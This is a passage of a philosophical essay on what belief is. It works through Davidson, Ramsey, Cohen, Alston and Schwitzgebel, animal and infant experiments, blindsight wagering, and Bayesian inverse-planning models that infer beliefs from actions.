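Davidson's main argument is that a creature can't have beliefs without the concept of belief, and can't have that concept without language.

Davidson supported the first step with an example about surprise. A man believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds nothing. Davidson thought that to be surprised, the man must not only change his belief but also notice the contrast between the old belief and the new one, and so believe that the old one was false. Davidson held that nobody could have a general stock of beliefs without being open to surprises like this.

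Infants give some reason to doubt that. In *Observing the unexpected enhances babies' learning and exploration* (2015), Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson showed 11-month-olds events such as a ball apparently passing through a wall or a toy car staying up without support. The infants preferred to explore the object that had behaved oddly, and how they explored it depended on how their expectation had failed. They tended to bang it if it had seemed to go through a wall and to drop it if it had seemed to float. Explaining this behaviour requires that the infants have expectations about the objects and a tendency to investigate when those expectations fail, but it doesn't obviously require that they think about their own expectations.

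Davidson could call these infants startled rather than surprised. He allowed that a creature may discriminate, learn and generalise without grasping the difference between what it believes and what is true. But then he needs a reason to say that belief requires the richer kind of surprise, and the example of the coin shows only that adults are capable of it. Roskies argues in *Davidson on Believers* that "concept of belief" can have several meanings, and that on each of them at least one of Davidson's premises is false. The premises are all true only if the meaning changes from one premise to another, and then the conclusion doesn't follow.

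For the second step, Davidson argued that having the concept of belief means understanding that a belief can be true or false, and so having the idea of a world that doesn't depend on what one believes. He thought talking to someone else was enough to give a creature this idea, since two speakers who disagree about whether a cat is in the oak must be thinking of the same oak. But his argument also requires that only talk could give a creature this idea, and he wrote, "I confess I do not know how to show this."

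Davidson offered an analogy with surveying instead of a proof. A man bolted to one spot can tell what direction something is in but not how far away it is. If he can move, he can take a second sighting and work out the distance. Davidson thought that two creatures get the idea of an objective world in a similar way, by responding to the same thing and to each other. Language connects them, like the line between the man's two positions. But the man takes both sightings himself, which suggests that the second creature may not be needed. A solitary animal can compare how a thing looks with how it feels, or where it seemed to be with where it turned out to be. Davidson would say that these are just different responses, and that nothing makes one of them wrong without a second creature.

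Malcolm's critic Donald Weiss had invented a case that tests this answer. Arthur is a superdog from another planet who hatches on Earth and never meets another creature. He heats a strange piece of metal, can't hammer it into shape, paces about, and then sits still for 15 minutes. Suddenly he leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Davidson agreed that if Arthur is surprised, he has beliefs and reflects on them, but complained that Weiss's description of Arthur's movements assumed what was in question. Arthur has no language, so if his behaviour is good evidence of surprise, it is also evidence against Davidson's second step, and it is hard to see what else a solitary animal could do to convince him.

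### Beliefs without exact sentences

Stephen Stich also started from the difficulty of saying what animals believe, in "Do Animals Have Beliefs?" (1979). He accepted that a dog has inner states which combine with its desires to produce behaviour, as our beliefs do. But he thought we can say what someone believes only if they share many of our related beliefs. A dog that digs for a bone knows nothing about skeletons, and it might be just as pleased with a well-made imitation. If so, "there is a bone here" misdescribes its state, and English has no better sentence for it. Stich concluded that we can't specify the content of an animal's beliefs, and that a state with no particular content hardly seems to be a belief.

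Dennett replied in *Kinds of Minds* (1996) that we shouldn't look for exact propositions. We describe a dog's belief with an approximate sentence because it helps us predict what the dog will do, and he saw no reason to expect a perfect one. This reply counters Stich's conclusion if some approximations are better than others. For example, we would expect the dog to stay by the oak if we took it to believe "the cat is up there", but not if we took it to believe "the cat is in the maple".

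José Luis Bermúdez offered a more definite way to choose between descriptions in *Thinking without Words* (2003), based on an idea Ramsey proposed in 1927. Ramsey considered a chicken that refuses a kind of caterpillar after bad experiences with it. Refusing the caterpillars is useful only if they are poisonous, so Ramsey suggested that the chicken believes they are poisonous. More generally, the content of a belief is the condition under which the actions it leads to would get the animal what it wants.

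Malcolm's dog wants to reach the cat. Barking up the oak makes sense if the cat is there, whatever the tree's age. So the dog believes that the cat is up the oak, and the question of whether it believes the cat is up the oldest tree doesn't arise. An experimenter can test whether "cat" is too specific. If the dog would chase a squirrel or a mechanical toy just as eagerly and for just as long, a vaguer word would describe its belief better.

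The method requires knowing what the dog wants, as Ramsey's required knowing what the traveller wanted, and it leaves many conditions to choose from in deciding what the dog believes. The dog's efforts also depend on the branch not breaking, but nobody would say that the dog believes that branches are strong. Bermúdez thought that a thinker has to put a thought into words to examine it, so he agreed with Davidson that creatures without language can't think about their own beliefs. But he denied that a creature must be able to do this to have beliefs.

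### How long a rat will wait

If animals have beliefs of this kind, researchers should be able to measure how strong they are. In *Neural correlates, computation and behavioural impact of decision confidence* (2008), Adam Kepecs and colleagues trained rats to smell a mixture of two odours and go to one of two ports, depending on which odour was stronger. A correct choice earned water. The closer the mixture was to half and half, the harder the choice. In one version the water came after a delay, so a rat that had chosen a port could either stay there or give up and start another trial.

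The rats were more willing to wait when they had better reason to be confident. A simple model shows what this should look like. Suppose that a rat's impression of a mixture varies randomly around the true percentage, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that the rat chooses by whether its impression is above or below 50. Its confidence depends on how far from 50 the impression is:

| Share of the first odour | Correct choices | Average distance from 50 when correct | Average distance from 50 when wrong |
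|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 73% | 11 | 6 |
| 68% | 96% | 19 | 4 |

An easy mixture should make the rat more confident than a hard one after a correct choice, but less confident after a wrong choice. This is because only a large error can push an impression of 68 below 50, and the impression then usually lands only just below. Kepecs and colleagues found that a model of this type fitted both the rats' willingness to wait and the firing of many cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain.

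Waiting works much like the detour of Ramsey's traveller. Let $c$ be the rat's credence that its choice was correct. Suppose that after a correct choice the water is equally likely to come in any second if it hasn't come already, at a rate $\lambda$. Let $V$ be the value of the water and $k$ the cost of each second. The longer the rat waits in vain, the more likely it is that it chose wrongly. It should leave when another second is no longer worth the cost, which is after

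$$t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left[\ln\frac{c}{1-c} + \ln\frac{\lambda V - k}{k}\right].$$

If the water takes 2 seconds on average and $k$ is a fifth of $\lambda V$, a rat with a credence of 0.8 should wait about 5.5 seconds and one with a credence of 0.6 about 3.6 seconds. An experimenter who doesn't know the water's value can still use the difference between the two waits, because the second term cancels out. Armin Lak and colleagues reported in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence* (2014) that a model of optimal waiting could account for rats' waiting times. When the researchers inactivated the orbitofrontal cortex, the rats chose as accurately as before, but their waiting times predicted less well whether they had chosen correctly.

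A rat could produce the pattern in the table by simple learning, without having to consider whether it made a mistake. It would have to learn about its own impressions: those close to half and half have led to water less often, so it waits less after having one. Learning only that some mixtures earn water more often than others would not produce the pattern, because the rat would then wait longer on easy mixtures whether it had chosen correctly or not, which is not what happened.

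The experiment is therefore weak evidence that rats think about their own beliefs, but much better evidence that they have something like credences. Even a rat that follows the simple rule expects water to a greater or lesser degree, and this expectation depends on evidence and guides what the rat does. That is all Ramsey required of a partial belief, though L. Jonathan Cohen would deny that waiting, however long, amounts to belief.

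Infants show a similar pattern. Louise Goupil and Sid Kouider, in *Behavioral and Neural Indices of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Preverbal Infants* (2016), had 18-month-olds remember which of two boxes hid a toy. The infants searched their chosen box longer when it was the right one. A weaker memory could explain the shorter searches, even if the infants weren't thinking about their memory. In another study the same year, 20-month-olds who could ask a parent for help did so more often when the task was hard, and made fewer mistakes as a result.

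### Chimpanzees that change their minds

In *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?*, Flores proposes a less demanding condition on belief than Davidson's. A believer must have the capacity to revise the belief rationally in response to evidence, even if distraction or a strong desire sometimes stops them from using it. They don't have to be able to justify the belief, so animals aren't excluded for lacking language.

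Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues tested something close to this in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (2025). A chimpanzee received a clue that food was in one of two boxes and chose a box. It then received a clue pointing to the other box and could choose again. Seeing the food was a strong clue, and hearing something rattle was a weaker one. The chimpanzees tended to switch when the new clue was stronger than the old one and to stick with their first choice when it was weaker.

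By itself, this could just mean that chimpanzees respond more strongly to sights than to sounds. A further experiment is harder to explain that way. The chimpanzees learned something that undermined a clue they already had, for example that a stone had made the rattle, and they took this into account. If they had simply associated rattling with food, they would have continued to do so after discovering the stone. The researchers concluded that chimpanzees weigh pieces of evidence against each other and reflect on them.

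They may have gone further than they needed to, since an animal could work out that stones rattle too without thinking about its own beliefs. But an animal that stops relying on a clue because it has found out what caused the clue is very close to discovering a mistake. Davidson would have to say what the chimpanzees still lack besides communication with others about it.

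## Belief as a disposition to feel that something is true, from 1989

L. Jonathan Cohen, an Oxford philosopher, defined the belief that p as a disposition "normally to feel it true that p and false that not-p" when one is attending to the issues that p raises or the things it refers to. The rats that waited for water and the chimpanzees that switched boxes gave evidence of their beliefs by acting, but Cohen denied that believing is a tendency to do anything. He set out his view in "Belief and Acceptance" (1989) and developed it in a book, *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992).

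On this definition, the woman with the umbrella still believes that it will rain while she is thinking about lunch, because she would feel it to be true if she thought about the weather. The word "normally" allows for occasions when the feeling doesn't come. Alston, in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, repeats some of Cohen's reasons why it might not: she may have trouble remembering, need to concentrate on something else, or have too many relevant beliefs for them all to come to mind at once.

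Hume and Russell identified an occurrent belief partly with a feeling. Cohen holds that a belief tends to produce the feeling, as brittleness tends to produce breaking. Ordinary usage gives him some support. McGinn, in *What is Belief?*, points out that the Oxford English Dictionary defines "believe" as "feel sure that (something) is true".

### The lawyer and her client

Cohen contrasted belief with acceptance. To accept a proposition is to make a policy of reasoning from it in a certain setting, whether or not it feels true. Engel (1998), in *Believing, Holding True, and Accepting*, recounts Cohen's example of a lawyer who believes her client is guilty but accepts, for the purposes of a trial, that he is innocent. Suppose someone has stolen money from a safe. The lawyer reasons that if her client didn't take it, somebody else did, so she looks for other people who had a key. But whenever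 she asks herself what happened, she feels that he did it.

She decided to accept his innocence when she took the case, and she can stop when the trial is over, but she could not have decided to feel that he was innocent. Cohen thought this difference mattered for juries too, and asked whether a verdict should declare what the jurors involuntarily believe or what they voluntarily accept. If a judge tells them to ignore a confession that the police obtained improperly, they may be unable to stop feeling that the defendant is guilty, but they can leave the confession out of their reasoning.

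Belief also comes in degrees, from having an inkling that something is so to feeling certain of it, while a premise is either in use or not. Engel gives an example from the philosopher Michael Bratman, in which a woman planning to build a house has several estimates of the cost. To find out whether she can afford to start, she accepts the highest ones. She doesn't believe the house will cost that much, and if someone offered her a bet on the final bill, she would name a lower figure.

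Cohen's third contrast concerns deduction. Someone who accepts several premises, and sees that a conclusion follows from them, has to accept the conclusion or give up a premise. But someone can believe the premises, see that the conclusion follows, and still not believe it. The woman considering the lottery may feel of each of the 1,000 tickets that it will lose, and have no tendency to feel that they will all lose. This gives Cohen a simple answer to the lottery paradox. Her feelings about the tickets are reasonable and she needn't change them, but she can't use all 1,000 propositions as premises in one argument.

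Acceptance, like assent, is all or nothing. But de Sousa understood assent as a bet on truth, and the lawyer isn't betting that her client is innocent. Engel says that her kind of acceptance aims at utility or success.

### Why not define belief by action or speech?

Cohen assigned to acceptance much of what earlier philosophers had used to define belief. While the lawyer is working on the case, she acts as if her client were innocent, which is Braithwaite's test of belief, and she counts his innocence among her premisses, which is what Price added to that test. She doesn't believe that he is innocent, so neither condition is enough for belief.

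Speech is no better as a test of belief. The lawyer tells the court that her client is innocent, and she isn't lying in the ordinary way, because everyone knows what a defence lawyer's job is. Alston gives an example in which no professional role explains the words. A philosopher weighs the arguments and concludes that they favour the view that people have free will and that determinism is false. She announces this as her position, defends it and draws conclusions from it. But the opposing arguments impress her too much for her to feel that it is true, in the way she feels that she is sitting in front of a computer.

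Ramsey's theory handles the example of the lawyer better than Braithwaite's does. Ramsey would ask what she would choose if only the truth about the theft affected the outcome. If someone found a hidden-camera recording and offered her £100 for correctly predicting what it showed, she would presumably say that it showed her client at the safe. She might also avoid leaving him alone with her handbag. Her choices outside the courtroom reveal what she believes, and Bratman's house-builder would likewise reveal her beliefs by how she bet.

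A better example for Cohen would be someone whose acceptance extended to every part of her life. Alston was interested in people who accept the main doctrines of Christianity without feeling sure of them, and who then pray, give money, bring up their children and face death on that basis. If such a person would risk as much on the doctrines as a confident believer would, her choices would be the same as the believer's and only the feeling would differ. Alston expected some difference in behaviour too, since firm believers act with less hesitation. It is hard to find a case in which acceptance and belief differ only in feeling, though Cohen's argument requires only that such a case is possible.

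Cohen also faces a difficulty here. Alston reports that Cohen made the use of premises part of acceptance only, not of belief. Malcolm's dog barks up the oak because, as most people would say, it thinks the cat is there. The dog has presumably not adopted a policy of using that as a premise. If belief is only a disposition to feel that something is true, Cohen has to explain how the dog's belief makes it bark. He can answer that a feeling may cause an action without being a tendency to act, as fear causes people to run. But then the connection between belief and action, which Ramsey thought was the important thing about belief, is just a fact about how animals happen to work.

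### Organisations, infants and computers

Cohen thought his distinction helped explain animals, infants and artificial intelligence. His remarks on organisations show how he might apply it. Gilbert and Pilchman, in *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups*, quote him as holding that organisations typically accept premises and pursue goals but do not experience beliefs or desires. His reasons were that an organisation, like a human adult, can put what it accepts into words, and that it "is not exposed at all to the chemical or physiological stimulation of feelings."

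These two considerations give the opposite result for an infant or a dog. Neither can put a policy into words, but both have bodies that produce feelings, so they might believe things without accepting anything. A computer that stores sentences and draws conclusions from them looks more like the organisation. On this view, language matters for acceptance and feeling matters for belief, whereas de Sousa and Davidson thought that a creature without language could have no specific beliefs, or none at all.

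To feel it true that the cat is in the tree, a dog would seem to need the concept of truth, which Davidson thought no dog had. Since one can have beliefs without that concept, Alston proposed changing the definition slightly, to speak of feeling it to be the case that p, or having a sense that p. A dog might well have a sense that the cat is in the tree.

Gilbert and Pilchman object to the argument about organisations. Cohen based his definition on individual human beings, and they argue that nobody should assume it fits groups without looking at how people ascribe beliefs to groups. In their example, Joe says "Lovely day!" to be pleasant, and Karen agrees for the same reason. When Fred grumbles about the weather, Karen tells him, "We think it's a lovely day!" She seems to be right about what she and Joe believe together, whatever either of them privately feels. Cohen can reply that "think"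 here just means "accept", and Joe and Karen do seem to be adopting a shared policy. But the warning applies equally to anyone who uses a definition drawn from adult humans to decide whether infants or machines have beliefs.

### Looking for the feeling

Ramsey's point about things people take for granted doesn't refute Cohen, because the woman crossing her kitchen isn't attending to whether the floor will hold. Ramsey was also less hostile to feelings of belief than that point suggests. In *Of the Ontology of Belief*, Hacker quotes a 1927 paper in which Ramsey described a belief as words, spoken or imagined, accompanied by "a feeling or feelings of belief or disbelief".

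But Hacker thinks that even if someone asks her whether the floor will hold, and she considers it, she has no feeling of the right kind. He argues that belief is neither a feeling nor a disposition to have one, partly from how people use the word "feel". To feel that something is so is usually to have a hunch or a presentiment. A woman can feel that her party will win the election, but it would be odd for her to say that she feels that 2 + 2 = 4, because she knows it. He also points out that people can describe what it was like to expect something, with a dry mouth and a pounding heart, but nobody has a comparable description of believing.

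Alston would say that Hacker is looking for the wrong thing. Alston uses "feel" broadly, to mean that things strike a person as being a certain way without her having to decide that they are. He doesn't mean a sensation or an emotion. When the woman considers the floor, it just seems to her that it will hold. This experience is familiar, and Alston's account describes the difference between the lawyer's two attitudes quite well.

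Gilbert and Pilchman report a criticism by the Finnish philosopher Raimo Tuomela that challenges this defence. Tuomela argued that the feelings Cohen describes are little more than the thought that the content of the belief is true. Hacker similarly objects that feelings such as being convinced or being sure already involve the concept of belief, so they can't be used to explain it. If Cohen means a distinctive feeling, he has to identify it, and neither Hume nor Russell managed to describe one. If he means only that the person would consciously take the proposition to be true, almost everyone can agree that believers tend to do this, and the word "feeling" adds very little.

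The second option, that to believe is to be disposed to judge consciously that something is so, is better. It is still a substantial claim, since Ramsey's account of belief as a readiness to act involves no conscious judgement. It also deals with Hacker's complaint that an interest in what someone believes is not an interest in her feelings. But it gives up Hume's idea that a special feeling, independent of the will, distinguishes believing something from merely thinking of it.

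The feeling may also not be enough for belief. Leslie Stevenson, in another criticism that Gilbert and Pilchman describe, imagined a person who feels that her husband is in the house although she knows that he is dead. Cohen can appeal to the rest of his definition. If she attends to whether her husband is alive, she will feel that he is not, and she senses his presence only when a stair creaks. But suppose that she sensed it whenever she thought about him, for months, and still never laid a place for him at dinner. Most people would say that she doesn't believe he is there, even though she feels that he is. Her refusal to rely on the feeling seems to matter more than the feeling.

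### Degrees of feeling and degrees of belief

Choice can depend on very small differences in credence. Suppose a woman can insure a £10,000 painting against theft for £50, and that money is worth the same to her whether or not she has lost the painting. Insurance is worthwhile if her credence in a theft is above 50/10,000, or 0.005, so she should buy it if her credence is 0.006 but not if it is 0.004. Considering a theft would very probably feel the same to her in both cases. The student at Stanford whose choices showed his credence to within 0.02 probably couldn't have determined it as precisely by introspection.

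Cohen allows degrees of belief, but a person could tell apart perhaps a dozen between an inkling and certainty. He could say that when the woman with the painting does the sum, she accepts outright the premise that about 1 in 200 such paintings are stolen each year and calculates from that, instead of relying on a degree of belief. This is plausible for people who read insurance tables, but it doesn't explain the rats that waited for water, because they presumably accepted no premises about percentages.

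Hacker draws the opposite conclusion from the fact that feelings have degrees. He thinks belief has none, so it can't be a feeling. A person can be more certain than her neighbour that it will rain, or more inclined to believe it, but she can't believe it more than he does. This is a fair remark about English, but it's not much of an objection to Ramsey or Cohen, because they used "degree of belief" to mean what Hacker calls certainty or confidence, and he agrees that confidence comes in degrees.

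Alston treats the feeling of confidence as an indicator of how strong a belief is. He gives two reasons why people ask "How sure are you?" when they want to know this. The feeling is easily accessible, and they assume that it rises and falls with the other things that make up a belief, such as how often and how readily the person relies on the belief. Alston thinks these usually vary together, but not always. Someone may feel very certain of something and seldom act on it, or the reverse. He is also somewhat uneasy about the notion of degrees of belief, because he is inclined to think that someone who flatly believes something finds it unquestionable, and that anything less is "thinking it likely" or "being inclined to suppose" it.

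### Alston's six tendencies

Alston took the distinction between belief and acceptance from Cohen but thought that Cohen had made too much of the feeling. He listed six tendencies that we expect in someone who believes that p:

- She will say yes if someone asks her whether p.
- If she considers whether p, she will feel it to be the case that p, with more or less confidence.
- She will believe what she takes to follow from p.
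- She will use p as a premise where it is relevant.
- She will be surprised if she learns that p is false.
- She will act in ways that would be appropriate if p were true, given her goals and her other beliefs.

He called them tendencies because other states of mind can prevent any of them from showing. He thought it unclear which belong to the meaning of "believe" and which are just things we know about believers, though he considered the first, second, fourth and sixth the strongest candidates.

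He gave two reasons why the feeling is closer to belief than behaviour is. People can act as if they believed something when they don't, and people who believe something seem to have a stronger tendency to feel that it is true than to act in any particular way. He admitted that people can also deceive themselves into thinking they feel sure. He refused to identify belief solely with a tendency to act.

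The feeling matters more in Alston's account than its place in the list suggests. He held that someone who accepts a proposition without believing it will have more or less the same tendencies as a believer, except the tendency to feel that it is true. His example is the captain of a defensive team in American football, who has to guess the opposing quarterback's next play. From experience, the captain thinks a run up the middle is most likely, so he accepts that this is coming and lines up his players to meet it. He doesn't feel sure, since nobody can predict exactly what a quarterback will do. So a person may have five of the six tendencies and still not believe, if the missing one is the feeling. Alston didn't say the same about someone who lacked only the tendency to be surprised.

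The captain is not an ideal example, because his credence explains his behaviour quite well. If he thinks there is a 50% chance of a run up the middle and smaller chances of several other plays, he will line up his players as he does, and he won't be very surprised if he is wrong. The philosopher who accepts free will is a better example, since nothing she does depends on her being prepared for the alternatives.

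### Schwitzgebel's professor

Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, took the idea of a list further. On his account, to believe that there is beer in the fridge is to fit, closely enough, a cluster of dispositions people associate with that belief. Some are behavioural, such as going to the fridge when one wants a beer. Some are phenomenal, meaning they concern conscious experience, such as saying silently to oneself that there is beer in the fridge or feeling surprised to find none. Others are cognitive, such as a readiness to conclude that there is beer in the house. He compared belief to a character trait. To be hot-tempered is just to be disposed to get angry over small things, cool down slowly and become frustrated easily.

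No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for belief, including the one Cohen chose. Schwitzgebel rejected the suggestion that feeling assent to a sentence is nearly sufficient, because people sometimes feel assent to sentences they don't really understand, and sometimes deceive themselves. Some failures to show a disposition don't count against a belief. For example, if Joe is stingy, he may not offer his guest a beer even though he believes he has some. Schwitzgebel doubted that anyone could state a general rule for which failures to excuse.

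The account differs most from its rivals over people who fit only part of the cluster. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, describes Juliet, a philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and sincerely holds that all races are equally intelligent. She argues for this often and well. But when she looks at a new class, the black students never seem bright to her. She is more surprised when a black student makes a clever remark than when a white or Asian student does, and her bias affects her marking. She may know this about herself and wish to change.

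Philosophers disagree about what such a person believes. Schwitzgebel lists proposals that she believes the races are equal and her other reactions come from something less than belief, that she believes the opposite and only wishes she didn't, that she believes both, and that she switches back and forth. Tamar Gendler held that such a person believes the races are equal but "alieves", in a more primitive way, that they are unequal. Schwitzgebel himself thinks she is somewhere in between, and that it isn't quite right to say either that she believes in equality or that she doesn't. He argued that, similarly, we shouldn't insist on deciding whether a man is brave if he is brave on Tuesdays and cowardly on Wednesdays.

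On Cohen's account, Juliet appears to believe that the races are equally intelligent, because she feels it true whenever she considers the question. But his definition also covers what a person feels when attending to the things the proposition refers to. Juliet attends to those things when she looks at her students, and at that moment it doesn't feel to her as if they are equally bright. Her surprise is also a feeling. Her feelings therefore conflict with each other as well as with her behaviour, and a definition based on feeling has to specify which of them count.

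Schwitzgebel uses her to separate judgement from belief. A judgement is a momentary event, such as a passing affirmation that something is so, whereas a belief continues while the believer thinks about other things. Ben, another of his characters, reads an email saying that the bridge on his way to work is closed and realises that he must take another road, but he drives towards the bridge the next two mornings. He judged correctly when he read the email, but his habits had not yet changed. If Schwitzgebel is right, even a sincere conscious judgement may fail to show what someone believes, which counts against the improved version of Cohen's theory as well as the original.

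Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, defend representationalism against Schwitzgebel. They say that his in-between cases are of different kinds. A man who can pick out an old friend's name from a list but can't recall it unaided has a stored representation that he has trouble reaching. Ben may have an old belief about his route, or just a habit, that takes over while he is half asleep. One version of Juliet says that all races are equally beautiful but responds more warmly to pictures of white people. Moore and Botterill suggest that she has a conscious belief and another informational state that works below consciousness. This seems less convincing for the Juliet who marks essays and sits on hiring committees, since her bias affects conscious decisions about particular people.

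Moore and Botterill's main objection is that most beliefs have no typical dispositions to cluster. Schwitzgebel relies on examples like beer, where nearly everyone wants similar things. But people who believe that it is 6.30 in the morning respond differently depending on what they want. Someone who wants to rest stays in bed, and someone with a train to catch gets up. The belief that Napoleon died on St Helena has almost no connection with anything most people want. The only disposition left is to say so when asked, and even this depends on wanting to be informative. Moore and Botterill conclude that a belief by itself doesn't incline people to do or feel anything in particular. A typical response comes from the belief together with other states, so the response is an effect of the belief and can't be what the belief consists in.

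This argument is strong about action, where it repeats the point of the umbrella example about beliefs and desires, but weaker about feeling. A woman who believes that Napoleon died on St Helena will, if she thinks about it, find that it seems true to her, whether she admires Napoleon, hates him or doesn't care. Cohen's disposition to feel that something is true is the one that varies least with what people want. Moore and Botterill would call this feeling an effect of belief too, and they may be right, but they haven't shown that it depends on her desires in the way that getting out of bed does.

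### Could something believe without being conscious?

Cohen's view implies that nothing without feelings has beliefs. Several philosophers have reached similar conclusions with other arguments. The American philosopher John Searle argued in 1990 that a state can be an unconscious belief only if it could in principle become conscious. Someone who has never heard of hydrogen may want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H2O. Searle thought that no facts about her neurons or behaviour alone could make her desire one for water and not for H2O. He argued that this difference exists in conscious thought, so an unconscious desire can be for water and not for H2O only if it can produce conscious thoughts.

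In *Mental Reality* (1994), the British philosopher Galen Strawson attacked the link between belief and behaviour by imagining the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures rooted to the ground who take a great interest in the local weather. They expect rain and hope for sun, but can do nothing about either and have no dispositions to behave at all. If such creatures are possible, belief doesn't require a tendency to act. They are harder for Ramsey to accommodate than Eriksson and Hájek's Zen monk, because the monk could act on his opinions if he came to want something, while the Weather Watchers already have wants and still can't act.

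The Weather Watchers example shows only that belief without behaviour is conceivable. The claim that there is no belief without consciousness needs a separate argument, which Declan Smithies gave in "The Mental Lives of Zombies" (2012). A zombie, in philosophy, is an imaginary creature that functions as we do but has no experience. Smithies rejected Searle's argument because scientists have good reason to ascribe to the visual system representations that never become conscious. His own argument relied on rationality. We can ask whether a belief is reasonable, but not whether it is reasonable for someone's visual system to represent a line as bent. Smithies held that only a creature capable of consciousness has states we can assess in this way, so a zombie would have no beliefs.

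In *Consciousness, Belief, and the Group Mind Hypothesis*, Overgaard and Salice set a condition for belief that is close to Cohen's but doesn't mention feelings. They hold that a state is a belief only if whoever has it is disposed to consciously judge that its content is true. They conclude that if there is no group consciousness, a group can't literally believe anything. Karen would then be speaking loosely about what she and Joe think of the weather.

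The best reply to these arguments is that something other than consciousness may explain the differences they rely on. A woman who wants water but has never heard of H2O will take the glass when someone calls it water, and look blank when someone calls it H2O. This difference is in how she connects one thing with another, and it would exist in a zombie too. The reply to Smithies is similar. The visual system goes on representing the line as bent whatever the woman learns about it, while her belief about the line changes when she measures it, and she can use that belief for any purpose. That may be why we call the belief reasonable or unreasonable. On this view, chimpanzees that disregard a rattle after discovering a stone have shown the kind of responsiveness to evidence that matters for belief, and what they feel is a separate question.

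This reply removes a reason for thinking that belief requires consciousness, but it doesn't show that a zombie would believe anything. Someone who finds it obvious that there would be nobody there to believe anything can keep that opinion. But she can't use the difference between water and H2O, or between a belief and a visual illusion, to show that everyone else must share it.

### Betting on what one can't see

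Some real people have information about their surroundings without the experience that usually accompanies it. Patients with blindsight have damage to the primary visual cortex, at the back of the brain, and say that they can't see anything in part of their visual field. Moore and Botterill mention that these patients can still tell shapes apart, respond appropriately to emotional faces and walk round objects in their path. Does a patient who steps round a chair but says nothing is there believe that there is a chair?

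Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey tried to use bets to find out what such a patient is aware of. In "Post-decision wagering objectively measures awareness" (2007), they tested a man known as GY, who had lost half his visual field to a brain injury in childhood. He said whether a pattern had appeared in his blind field, then bet a small or a large stake on his answer, which he won if he was right and lost if he was wrong. He was right about 70% of the time, but he chose the large stake after only about half of his correct answers.

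Someone who knew GY's record would always have chosen the large stake, because at 70% accuracy each pound staked wins 0.7 − 0.3 = 40p on average. The researchers concluded that he was not aware of the information guiding his answers. They preferred bets to asking him because a bet gives a person a reason to use whatever he knows.

Their critics thought that the bets measured something else as well. Aaron Schurger and Shlomo Sher pointed out in 2008 that people tend to dislike losing money more than they like winning the same amount. If a loss weighs $\ell$ times as much as an equal gain, someone with a credence of $c$ in his answer should choose the large stake only when

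$$c - (1-c)\,\ell > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad c > \frac{\ell}{1+\ell}.$$

If losses weigh twice as much as gains, he needs a credence above 0.67 to choose the large stake, and if they weigh two and a half times as much, he needs one above 0.71. A man who was fully aware of being 70% reliable might then choose the small stake every time. Stephen Fleming and Raymond Dolan tested this on people with normal sight in 2010 and found that their bets changed with the size of the possible loss, even when the stimuli were equally visible. The neuroscientist Anil Seth objected that a bet shows what someone thinks about his own answer, which may differ from what he consciously sees.

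Ramsey gave the problem with losses as a reason for not measuring belief by bets on money. Seth's objection matters less for belief than for awareness, since someone studying belief wants to know how confident a person is in his answer. If the bets are even a rough measure of confidence, GY had little confidence that the pattern was there. Cohen would agree that he lacked the belief, because it didn't feel true to him. So in this experiment, how GY bet seems to match how he felt. The information that produced 70% accuracy was missing from both his bets and his experience, and a functionalist can say that it was too isolated from the rest of his mind to be a belief.

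In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block had already imagined a different kind of patient. This "superblindsighter" has trained himself to guess without being prompted, and the thought that there is an X in front of him simply comes to him, although he has no visual experience of one. He trusts these thoughts and would bet heavily on them. On Cohen's definition he believes that the X is there, because it feels true to him, and his lack of visual experience makes no difference. The patient who steps round the chair is harder to describe, because he might well bet money that the floor is clear and still walk round the chair.

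## Computer models that infer beliefs from actions, from 2000

If a man walks up to a café, looks through the window and walks away, most people who see him will quickly conclude that he thought it was open, without offering him any bets. Since about 2000, psychologists and computer scientists have written programs that make similar inferences from movements and choices. Psychologists use them as theories of how people understand each other, and engineers use them to work out what a person or a machine is trying to do.

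### Planning in reverse

A planning program starts with beliefs and desires and works out what to do. Inverse planning works backwards from what someone did to the beliefs and desires that would have led to it. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed it as a model of how people understand actions in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), and used it to infer beliefs and desires together in *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2011).

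The calculation is an application of Bayes's rule. If $b$ is a belief, $d$ a desire and $a$ an act, then

$$P(b,d \mid a) \;\propto\; P(a \mid b,d)\,P(b,d),$$

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is how likely the observer thought that combination of belief and desire before seeing the act. Since many combinations of credence and utility fit the same act, the observer relies partly on which were likelier to begin with, and ends up with a probability for each combination.

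The observer also needs to know how likely someone with a given belief and desire is to do $a$. Most models assume that people choose better acts more often, but not always:

$$P(a \mid b,d) = \frac{e^{\beta\, EU(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta\, EU(a')}}.$$

Here $EU(a)$ is the expected utility of act $a$, and the sum in the denominator covers all available acts. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably people choose well. If it is 0, they choose at random, and if it is very large, they almost always choose the best act.

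Suppose a student leaves his office for lunch and sees a Korean food truck, where a meal is worth 6 to him. A Mexican truck may be parked out of sight behind the building, and the effort of going to look counts as −2. A Mexican meal is worth 10 to him if he prefers that food and 2 if he doesn't, and his credence that the truck is there is either 0.9 or 0.1. The observer considers the four combinations of preference and credence equally likely and sets $\beta$ at 1. The student then goes to look.

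| He prefers | His credence that the Mexican truck is there | Expected utility of looking | Chance that he looks | Probability once he has looked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican | 0.9 | 7.6 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Mexican | 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Korean | 0.9 | 4 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Korean | 0.1 | 4 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

In the top row, for example, looking is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 − 2 = 7.6, compared with 6 for going straight to the Korean truck. The observer's probability that he prefers Mexican food rises from 0.5 to 0.81, and her probability that he expected to find the Mexican truck rises from 0.5 to 0.77. With $\beta$ set at 3, she would have been 99% sure of the top row. How much she learns from the walk therefore depends on how rational she thinks he is.

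### The food trucks

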